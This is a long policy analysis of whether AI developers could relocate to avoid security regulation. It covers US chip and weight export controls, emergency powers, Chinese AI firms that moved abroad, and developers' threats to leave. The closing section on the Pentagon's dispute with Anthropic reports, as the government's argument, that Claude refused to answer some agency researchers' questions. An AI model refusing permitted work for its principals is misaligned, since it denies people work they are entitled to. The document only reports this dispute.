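BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the June directive against Anthropic was such a letter and covered any export, re-export or transfer of the two models. BIS normally justifies these letters by citing a danger that someone will misuse or divert the goods, which would be harder to claim about a company's own data centre in Oslo.

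The foreign direct product rule can apply to replacement chips because it puts some goods made abroad under American export law. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* explains that a chip can be covered if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory where some essential equipment, including testing equipment, is itself a product of such technology. Chip factories everywhere rely on American tools, so almost every leading AI chip is covered.

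The 2024 version of the chip rule applied only to certain destinations and to companies with parents in embargoed countries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule kept this worldwide scope but cancelled most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Norway is therefore already under American jurisdiction, although its buyer needs no licence yet. Woodruff's claim about the supply chain is well founded, and it holds wherever a developer's existing chips are.

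BIS has begun trying to control chips already installed abroad, which is harder than controlling exports. The November rule requires suppliers and operators to get a licence if a data centre anywhere gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review points out that this can apply to chips already in place if their use changes. BIS could write a similar rule for developers that have left the US, though Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

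### Model weights

Woodruff's weakest claim is that taking the intellectual property would be illegal. The law firm Pillsbury explained that the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights remained law while the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The November rule removed that control. No general rule now stops an American developer from copying its models to a data centre in London, though a particular model may contain technology that BIS controls for other reasons.

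The June letter shows how quickly the government could fill this gap for one company. But timing matters more for weights than for chips, because a model copied abroad before such a letter arrives stays there. Chips abroad wear out and need replacing, which gives Washington another chance to intervene. A ban would still hurt a company that had copied its model abroad, since the copy would be obsolete within a year or so and its successors would need new chips.

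### Emergency powers

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. An American company that leaves because it dislikes an American rule is not obviously a foreign threat, so the president would have to describe the threat as a foreign power gaining access to the models. President Biden made a similar argument in 2023 when he used IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. The argument would be harder to make if the company moved to Canada.

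Courts rarely second-guess these emergency declarations. Chief Justice John Roberts said in February that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one declared during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

IEEPA's main blocking power also requires that a foreigner have some interest in the property. This requirement is easy to meet, since an interest held by a Norwegian landlord, a foreign bank or the company's own foreign subsidiary would be enough. The president can regulate currency exchange and the export of securities even without such an interest. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal $10 billion transfer could lead to a $20 billion fine. People who deliberately break the law face up to 20 years in prison.

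Two of IEEPA's exemptions would help people who want to leave. The president can't use the law to stop ordinary travel or the spending that goes with it, so a researcher can fly to London and live there. He also can't use it to regulate the export of "information or informational materials" in any format. According to the encyclopedia article *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Congress added this second exemption in 1988 to protect Americans' right to receive information from abroad, and the Treasury has read it narrowly. In 2020 federal judges relied on the exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

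A model's weights are a file of numbers, so a developer could argue that they are informational material. IEEPA's exemption for such material does not protect items under national security export controls, but it defines those controls by reference to an older export law that Congress largely repealed in 2018, so a court would have to decide how that limit works today. The government could not avoid the argument by using ordinary export law, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally bars it from controlling items that IEEPA's exemptions protect. A developer could therefore raise the argument against a letter like the one in June.

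### What courts might do

Congress has barred most ordinary lawsuits over export controls, so a developer challenging them would have to argue that the government had violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers. The closest recent ruling on emergency powers is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let the president impose tariffs. Woodruff thinks the ruling would not help a company that wanted to leave, because a tariff is a tax and he is considering outright bans.

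When the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's tariffs, six justices agreed that tariffs differ in kind from the powers listed in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which include blocking and prohibiting transactions. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quotes the dissent's remark that nobody in the case disputed the president's power to embargo all imports from a country.

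A developer could get more help from a part of the opinion that only three justices joined. Roberts wrote there that a president who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear permission from Congress, even in an emergency. Using IEEPA to keep an American company out of a friendly country would be unusual. But the law expressly mentions prohibiting transfers of property, so its text supports such a restriction much more clearly than it supported tariffs.

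A free speech claim would start from the 1999 encryption ruling. That precedent is weak, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Model weights are also harder to describe as speech than source code, because people write and read source code but cannot read weights. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, even though it assumed that the law affected speech.

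The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A company that is denied an export licence still owns its chips and can use them domestically, so a court would probably not consider the denial a taking. Even if the company won, it would normally receive money rather than permission to leave.

The June directive settled none of these questions. The Commerce Department ended it on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

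### Gradual moves and friendly hosts

Critics of Woodruff's argument point out that the US government has been fairly relaxed about chips going abroad. It approved the Gulf projects, and in January BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on some chip sales to China. Woodruff replies that those sales benefit American companies such as Nvidia and make other countries rely on American technology. The government can also stop the sales later, whereas it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

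That answer works well for a company that moves its headquarters but poorly for one that moves only its training. A developer that builds in Abu Dhabi but stays based in San Francisco keeps its profits at home and spreads American technology, so by Woodruff's reasoning an administration might welcome the move.

Under the November rule, recipients with American headquarters don't need the new licence for chips sent to the five added countries, though they must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A developer can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily if it keeps its headquarters in the United States.

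Woodruff imagines a company that wants to escape all American pressure. He expects even a gradual departure to provoke the government, and thinks the company would struggle to separate itself from American banks and cloud providers. A developer that only wants to avoid a rule about buildings in the United States can keep its bank, its cloud provider and its good relations with Washington.

Punishing a company that moved to an allied country such as France or Canada would also anger that country's government. Mistral, a French company whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, buys American chips without interference from the US government. Woodruff suggests that sanctions could target a departing company's leaders and its access to particular American services. He also notes that the United States has pressured allies before, over bank secrecy, chip sales to China and trade with Iran.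 In those cases it wanted allies to act against tax evaders or hostile states, and persuading an ally to give up a valuable new employer would be harder.

Woodruff's argument is therefore strong for an open, complete departure and much weaker for a slow shift of training to allied countries. He also accepts that individual researchers can leave with their own money.

### Rules that follow the company

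A government doesn't have to stop a company from leaving if it can apply its rules abroad. The simplest way to do this is to regulate sales. If every model offered to American customers must meet a security standard, a developer in Norway can avoid the standard only by giving up those customers, so f in the earlier inequality is close to 1.

The bills now before Congress would probably differ in how easily they could apply abroad. The size tests in the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act count computing operations or money, regardless of where a company trained its model. But American courts presume that a law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. A review before release, as in the American AI Security Act, applies to the American market, so it could cover a foreign-trained model fairly easily. A court would look for clear wording before applying a duty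 to guard weights in an Oslo data centre, because that duty concerns conduct abroad. Congress could remove most of the doubt by making the protection of weights a condition of selling in the United States.

Governments can also regulate their citizens abroad. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help make some advanced chips in China, even if they work there for a Chinese company. A similar rule could stop Americans from working for a developer that had left to avoid security requirements. But it would not bind the many foreign researchers in the industry, and it would give those on visas a reason not to become citizens.

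A third method is to attach conditions to American chips. The Commerce Department can include security conditions in a chip export licence, but exports to Britain or Norway don't need one. The AI Diffusion Rule would also have covered some model weights that companies produced abroad on chips made with American technology, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But it exempted companies with headquarters in the United States and certain allied countries, so a developer that moved to London would probably have been exempt.

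Chip rules can also apply to a company because of who owns it. Crowell & Moring (2026) reports guidance from May confirming that the licence requirement for Chinese companies covers their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. All these chip rules become less effective if buyers can get good chips that don't depend on American technology.

### The Brussels and California effects

A large market's rules can spread to places where they don't legally apply. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in 1995, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect for the European Union. Sometimes other governments copy the rule. Congress raised national car emission standards to California's level in 1990, and in 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer standards. Other times, companies follow the strict rule everywhere because making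 one product is cheaper than making two.

Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, applies Bradford's five conditions for the effect to AI:

- The market is large enough that companies won't abandon it.
- The government has the staff and powers to enforce the rule.
- Its lawmakers want strict standards.
- Companies can't avoid the rule by moving whatever it regulates.
- Selling one version everywhere is cheaper than making a separate version for the strict market.

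He put the chance of a California effect at about 80 per cent for rules on personal data in training, and about 20 per cent for rules triggered by the amount of computing used. The second figure was lower because he doubted that the public wanted such rules, and because he thought a company could copy a model partway through training and sell that weaker version in California. California has since passed a law with a computing threshold, which weakens his first reason.

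Rules about protecting model weights could readily extend abroad. The same weights serve customers everywhere, and a thief needs only one badly guarded copy, so a government could reasonably require a company to protect every copy it holds. A requirement for review before release would have less reach, because a company can release a model abroad while it waits for approval at home. In 2024, Meta similarly withheld some of its models from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation.

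The effect also fails when a developer doesn't need to sell in the market with strict rules. A Chinese company with plenty of customers at home can ignore an American standard, and if it publishes its model's weights, anyone can download them.

### Making it less attractive to leave

If allies adopted the same standard, a developer would save little by moving between them. In the invented example, raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 raised the break-even cost to $70 billion a year. But each ally would gain by offering slightly lighter rules to attract the developer. Agreement also takes time. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2023, months after the United States had acted alone, even though only a few countries had to agree. A security standard would need to include the Gulf states and Malaysia, which badly want data centres and have less reason to follow the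 United States.

A government could instead pay part of the cost. Suppose a mandate would cost the hypothetical developer $20 billion a year, above the $14 billion at which leaving becomes worthwhile. A public payment of $8 billion a year would reduce the developer's cost to $12 billion, and it would stay. Over five years, that would cost taxpayers $40 billion per company. The government also couldn't easily tell which companies would have stayed anyway, since every developer would have a reason to exaggerate its costs and its willingness to leave.

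Size thresholds are an easy way to protect small companies, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer earns little. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer with less than $50 million in revenue would fall outside the large tier no matter how much it spent on training. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A company like this could be a target for spies if its model were good, even if it had no sales.

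## Chinese AI companies that moved abroad

Chinese AI companies face security rules from both the United States and China. The United States began restricting their access to advanced chips in 2022 and later limited American investment in them. In 2026 China began to control their foreign funding, technology exports and researchers' travel. The best-documented company to leave is the maker of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research or building a website with little supervision.

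### Manus

Xiao Hong, a software engineer from southern China, set up Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in 2022. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan but sold mainly to customers in North America, Japan and South Korea. According to *How Meta's newest acquisition target got around worries over its ties*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint, Manus ran on American AI models that were not available in China. When the company showed the product in March 2025, most of its engineers were still in China. The founders turned down investment offers from several Chinese local governments because they feared scrutiny in the West.

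Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm, led a $75 million funding round for Manus that spring. The Treasury Department began to review whether the round had broken American rules that restrict investment in Chinese companies working on AI. In July Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off dozens of employees and moved to Singapore. Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that Manus did not ask Chinese regulators for approval, and that Butterfly Effect then reincorporated in Singapore. Many officials in Washington stopped worrying about the company after that.

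The American investment rule explains Manus's move better than access to chips or Chinese regulation does. KrASIA, a business news site, wrote at the time that access to advanced chips was a major factor, but this is doubtful because Manus built its product on other companies' models and did not train its own. KrASIA also cited reports that Manus wanted to reduce its exposure to Chinese regulation, but China had not yet introduced most of the controls described below.

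Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus. Reuters put the price at more than $2 billion, while the Wall Street Journal's sources said $2.5 billion, including $500 million to retain employees. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. Beijing seemed to have few ways to interfere with a company in Singapore.

China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January. In March, regulators summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for talks and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. Manus employees had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices. *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*,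 an article in The Decoder, cites a Financial Times source who thought the order was mostly a warning to others, because a completed deal is so hard to undo.

Meta undid the deal anyway, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Manus declared itself independent on 1 September, with its founders still in charge. Under30CEO's *AI Agents for Business Get a $500M Vote as Manus Goes Independent* (2026), a less reliable source, adds that the original investors bought back Meta's shares in Manus.

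In October Manus raised more than $500 million from a group led by the Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*. Bloomberg had reported a possible valuation of $4 billion, but the company did not confirm it. Manus is hiring a team to develop products for China, a market it had left, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

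China reversed Manus's sale to Meta but apparently not its move to Singapore. *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, an Economist article of 1 December carried by the Hindustan Times, still calls Manus a Singaporean company. Beijing had little direct power over a Singapore-based company with a Californian owner, but it had power over two founders who had come when it summoned them. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from advertisers in China, which probably gave it a reason to comply.

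Carl Li, a partner at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, said on LinkedIn that regulators now look beyond where a company is incorporated and may also consider where it developed its technology, where its founders live and what nationality they hold. Ben Chester Cheong, a lecturer in Singapore, told Reuters that the order would not stop Chinese companies from moving to Singapore, but that they may have to show that their management and research have really moved.

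### How Beijing tightened its controls

Before the Manus order, Chinese regulators had already told several private technology companies to refuse American investment unless the government approved it, Bloomberg reported on 24 April. The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies* names Moonshot AI and StepFun, which both train large language models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly told not to let shareholders sell their shares to American investors without approval. An American fund that wants to invest in a Chinese AI developer may therefore have to satisfy both the Chinese and American governments.

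Beijing also put pressure on companies incorporated abroad. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all have parent companies in the Cayman Islands, and many start-ups did the same to make it easier to raise money abroad. In March China's securities regulator said it had told some companies with such structures to unwind them. It has influence over them because Chinese companies need its approval to list in Hong Kong.

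StepFun was among the first to comply. Two sources in The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* said that a Chinese parent suited StepFun better because it had so much state funding, so the regulator's pressure may not have been the only reason for the change. By May StepFun had finished the change and raised $2.5 billion, according to The Standard's *Stepfun, China's AI Six Tigers, finishes new US$2.5b funding round*. Moonshot was undecided in the spring, but Seyfferth (2026), in *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf*, reported in November that it was dissolving its Cayman parent before listing in Hong Kong. Such a change takes six to twelve months and could make it harder to raise foreign money, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*.

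These companies moved only their legal entities back to China, since their researchers had never left. But with the parent company under Chinese law, Beijing could more easily block a sale like Manus's.

#### Technology exports

In July The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed such limits with the model developers Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list. The revised list was still a draft a month later, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, although The Economist describes the export bans as laws that China has already passed.

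The draft would ban exports of six AI technologies, including the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data. Another 17 would need a licence. These include the weights and source code of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the FRONTIER Act
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

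ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis of the draft, found that no Chinese model had reached the operations threshold by 20 October, though four had reached the parameter threshold. The ranking test could cover many more, because ranking bodies disagree and the draft does not name one.

The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it would not affect published weights. Running a covered model in a foreign data centre would count as an export. A Chinese developer that owns the data centre could get an automatic licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Under these terms, Chinese companies could still expand abroad but would find it harder to transfer their technology to a foreign owner.

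Under a part of the October announcement that took effect immediately, companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies. Exporting includes letting a foreign owner take control of technology in China. ChinaTalk argues that this "effectively codifies the Manus case", because reincorporating abroad would no longer take a company outside Chinese jurisdiction. A company that does all its development in Singapore from the start would probably have nothing to register.

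#### Travel

In May Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad. According to the report, China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and state company heads, but was now extending them to people at private firms whom officials chose for their importance to the country. Nobody outside the government knows how many people the limits cover.

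On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips abroad, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Bloomberg warned that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough for the list. The invented company described earlier had a similar reason to leave at once if it expected exit controls to tighten.

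### Founders who still leave

The Economist found that Chinese founders still move to Singapore, but more discreetly. More companies have what the article calls "hybrid" structures, with some founders who are Chinese citizens and some who are not. Other founders arrive with little more than an idea and start their companies in Singapore, which means giving up Chinese state grants and subsidies.

One of these companies makes software that turns text in images into editable text. Chinese and Singaporean citizens run it from Singapore, while contractors in Chengdu, in south-western China, do most of the engineering. Its bosses think it would be worth 10 to 15 times as much in America as in China. A founder raising $5 million for a company worth $20 million has to sell a quarter of it, but at 10 to 15 times that valuation would have to sell only about 2 per cent. The bosses are looking for American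 investors, so their estimate is probably optimistic.

Founders also have commercial reasons to leave China, independent of security rules. Chinese consumers are reluctant to pay for AI subscriptions, competitors copy new products almost immediately, and shares of the developers MiniMax and Zhipu have fallen 91 and 85 per cent from their highs this year.

Several new arrivals told the Economist that they would not return to China because of the reported travel limits on relatives. This is the most direct evidence that China's security measures are driving people away, but it comes from a handful of interviews, and nobody has counted the departures. Chinese authorities could reach the Manus founders only because the founders went to Beijing, and others have now learned not to go.

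### Training on rented chips in south-east Asia

Large Chinese companies moved part of their training abroad while keeping their headquarters and most of their staff at home. Alibaba and ByteDance trained new models in south-east Asian data centres that they leased from non-Chinese operators, according to a Financial Times report cited in Digital Watch's *AI development by Chinese companies shifts abroad*. The practice reportedly grew after April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The companies did not comment, and Reuters could not verify the report. DeepSeek trained in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips, and it worked with the Chinese company Huawei on replacements.

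The arrangement depended on the difference between owning a chip and using it. Since October 2023 the United States had required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world for an entity headquartered in China. If Alibaba had bought the chips for its own building in Malaysia, the seller would have needed a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent Alibaba time on them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS, the export control agency, had advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity.

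The agency said in October 2023 that it was worried about such rentals. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted them, but Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) pointed out that the gap reopened when the Trump administration dropped the rule.

The interim rule of November 2026 closed most of the gap. It allows at most about 760 Nvidia H100 chips without a licence, far too few to train a frontier model. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would need about two years to complete the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for the largest Chinese training runs. A developer also can't split the work among several small sites, because the limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres.

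According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. BIS also now says its 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main user was a Chinese company, so operators could face penalties for contracts they had thought were legal.

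National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the new rule does not cover chips inside the United States because nobody has exported them, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent them there. Buying chips directly has proved difficult. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. They also report that Nvidia has since stopped shipments of the H200, the main chip the administration had agreed to let it sell.

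### Megaspeed

Renting chips abroad seemed to be legal, but shipping them on to China was not. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, of shipping chips to China. Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. By November 2025, it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. This made it the largest Nvidia customer in south-east Asia, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

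The American inquiry began in 2024. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The department did not blacklist Megaspeed. On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China called the spying claims groundless. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later.

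On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American technology and will usually not get one. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and helped finance Megaspeed through a Malaysian subsidiary, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips and says it will challenge the decision.

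The scandal probably had more effect on the blacklisting than on the content of the rental rule, which BIS released on 16 November. Officials could hardly have written the 132-page rule in the two weeks after the New York Times story. But WilmerHale sees signs that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it, and the scandal may have settled the dispute. Some members of Congress now want to go further and permanently ban Chinese companies from remote access to the most advanced chips.

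### Why American developers have different incentives

The Chinese companies and founders who moved wanted things that American developers already have at home. Alibaba and ByteDance went abroad for American chips, and Manus and the founders in Singapore went for American investors. In the earlier inequality, D (the yearly profit lost by moving) was probably negative for Manus, because China was a worse base for a company with foreign customers and an American investor. D is large and positive for an American developer, since the United States receives most of the world's AI chips and private AI investment.

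Manus was also much easier to move than a frontier developer. It had no models of its own to transfer and no large training sites, and its staff was small enough to resettle within months. None of the leading Chinese model developers is known to have moved its headquarters abroad, even though the American chip controls gave them a strong reason to consider moving.

The rented data centres are the closest parallel for American companies. They show that a large developer can move important training runs to another country without moving its headquarters, and that a government can take three years to respond. But Alibaba and ByteDance were avoiding the rules of a foreign government, which had to work through chip sellers and data centre owners. An American developer avoiding a security mandate this way would be dealing with its own government, which can give it orders directly.

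The two governments also have different means of stopping a departure. China kept Manus's founders in the country, but it could not cut off the company's access to chips or American models. The United States can restrict chips and money, but it has no ready equivalent of China's travel approvals for private researchers. American founders are therefore freer to leave than Chinese ones, but they have less reason to, because the investors who attract Chinese founders are mostly in the United States.

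This could change if an American rule cut developers off from something essential, as the chip controls did to Chinese companies. A duty to guard model weights would raise a developer's costs but leave its chips, investors and customers in place. A long ban on training, like the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, would make a developer's chips nearly useless at home and give it a reason to look for a country where it could use them, much as Alibaba did.

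## Threats and responses of American developers since 2023

American developers have warned more than once that regulation would drive AI work away. None of the leading ones has since moved its headquarters or main laboratories to another country.

### OpenAI and the European Union

In May 2023 the European Parliament was adding duties for general-purpose models to the draft AI Act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London on 24 May that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. He worried that the draft might class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused him of attempting blackmail. On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

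OpenAI then expanded in Europe, announcing a Dublin office that September and later adding others, including in Paris and Munich. In July 2025 it agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to do.

The law OpenAI accepted was milder than the draft Altman had criticised. The final Act put general-purpose models in their own category and reserved the heaviest duties for the most powerful ones. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat such systems as high-risk. France and Germany also wanted lighter rules, to protect their own developers, so it is hard to say how much Altman's threat contributed.

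### Withholding a product

Altman was threatening to withdraw a product from Europe. OpenAI trained its models in the United States and would have continued to do so, so no laboratory would have left Europe.

A developer can withhold a product quickly and easily reverse the decision. At the end of March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service within about a month. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones in 2024, blaming the EU's competition rules, and introduced them the following spring.

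An American developer gains little by withdrawing from its home market. If a US rule required it to guard the weights it stores in Texas, it would still have to guard them after it stopped selling to Americans. If the rule covered sales instead, the developer could escape it only by giving up its largest market.

### California's safety bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, came closer to a security mandate than the state's current law. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to protect those models against theft and be able to shut them down. On 21 August 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California for better opportunities elsewhere.

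Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were, so f in the earlier inequality would have been close to 1. His reply also largely answers Kwon's point about engineers, because an engineer who moved to Texas would probably have worked for a company under the same rules.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody could test the prediction. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still had their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area.

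xAI is a partial exception. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, a Texas company, but Elon Musk presented the merger as a way to build data centres in space. He had announced SpaceX's own move from California in 2024, and gave as his reason a state law about what schools tell parents about their children's gender identity. xAI's direct response to California's AI laws was a lawsuit. In December 2025 it challenged a separate law that makes developers describe their training data.

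The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California for a reason unrelated to safety rules: the state might block the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. When the attorney general, Rob Bonta, let the plan proceed that October, he announced that OpenAI had committed to stay. Altman wrote that he had told Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave the way other companies do.

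### Why companies threaten to leave

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply with the rule or evade it. If they evade it, the government tolerates this or tightens enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. A company can also withdraw from the market, as Google did in China over censorship. Companies are more likely to comply when evading a rule would hurt them more than obeying it, or when they fear that harsher rules will follow.

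Governments are in a weaker position when several regulate at once, because they compete for AI companies and investment. Companies can play them off against each other to evade rules or shape them. Lancieri and colleagues think Mistral partly succeeded in shaping the EU's rules. They also say technology companies blocked enforcement of European privacy law by capturing Ireland's privacy regulator.

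A company can therefore gain by threatening to leave even if it never would, because officials can't see what leaving would cost it. OpenAI's threat to leave Europe is consistent with this model, though the model doesn't estimate how often officials give in. If they do, the final law may lack the provisions that would have driven companies out. The lack of departures after the AI Act and SB 53 would then be weak evidence of how developers would respond to stricter laws.

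*AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) describes a trade-off for governments, which can either accept that companies will seek out lighter rules or split the market into separate national regimes. Countries with similar interests might agree on common rules, but Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation. They also thought President Trump's January 2025 order loosening federal AI policy might encourage companies to move operations to the United States. In 2026 the same administration took two actions against Anthropic that were among the harshest any American developer has faced.

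### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began over contract terms. The department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog post that draws on CNBC's reporting. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the talks collapsed.

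According to Anthropic's March complaint, reproduced on the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), in late February the president ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. Hours later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it.

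Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the military and supply Anthropic's compute. If the government had enforced Hegseth's declaration literally, Anthropic could have had to shut down or look for compute that no American military supplier controlled. The formal determination of 3 March was narrower. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says it barred Anthropic's products from the supply chain for the department's own contracts. The government had normally used the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

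Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A judge in California temporarily blocked the blacklisting in March, and the final rulings came in August and September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how differences between the laws led the two courts to opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
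|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Position in early December | Permanent injunction against the designation | Exclusion from defence contracts allowed while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

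The California judge, Rita Lin, also found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, calling the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

The appeals court thought the department's fears were reasonable. According to Steptoe, the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department argued that a refusal during combat could get people killed. The court did not require proof that Anthropic intended harm. One of the majority's reasons applies to almost any AI supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trained the model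 and could in theory update it.

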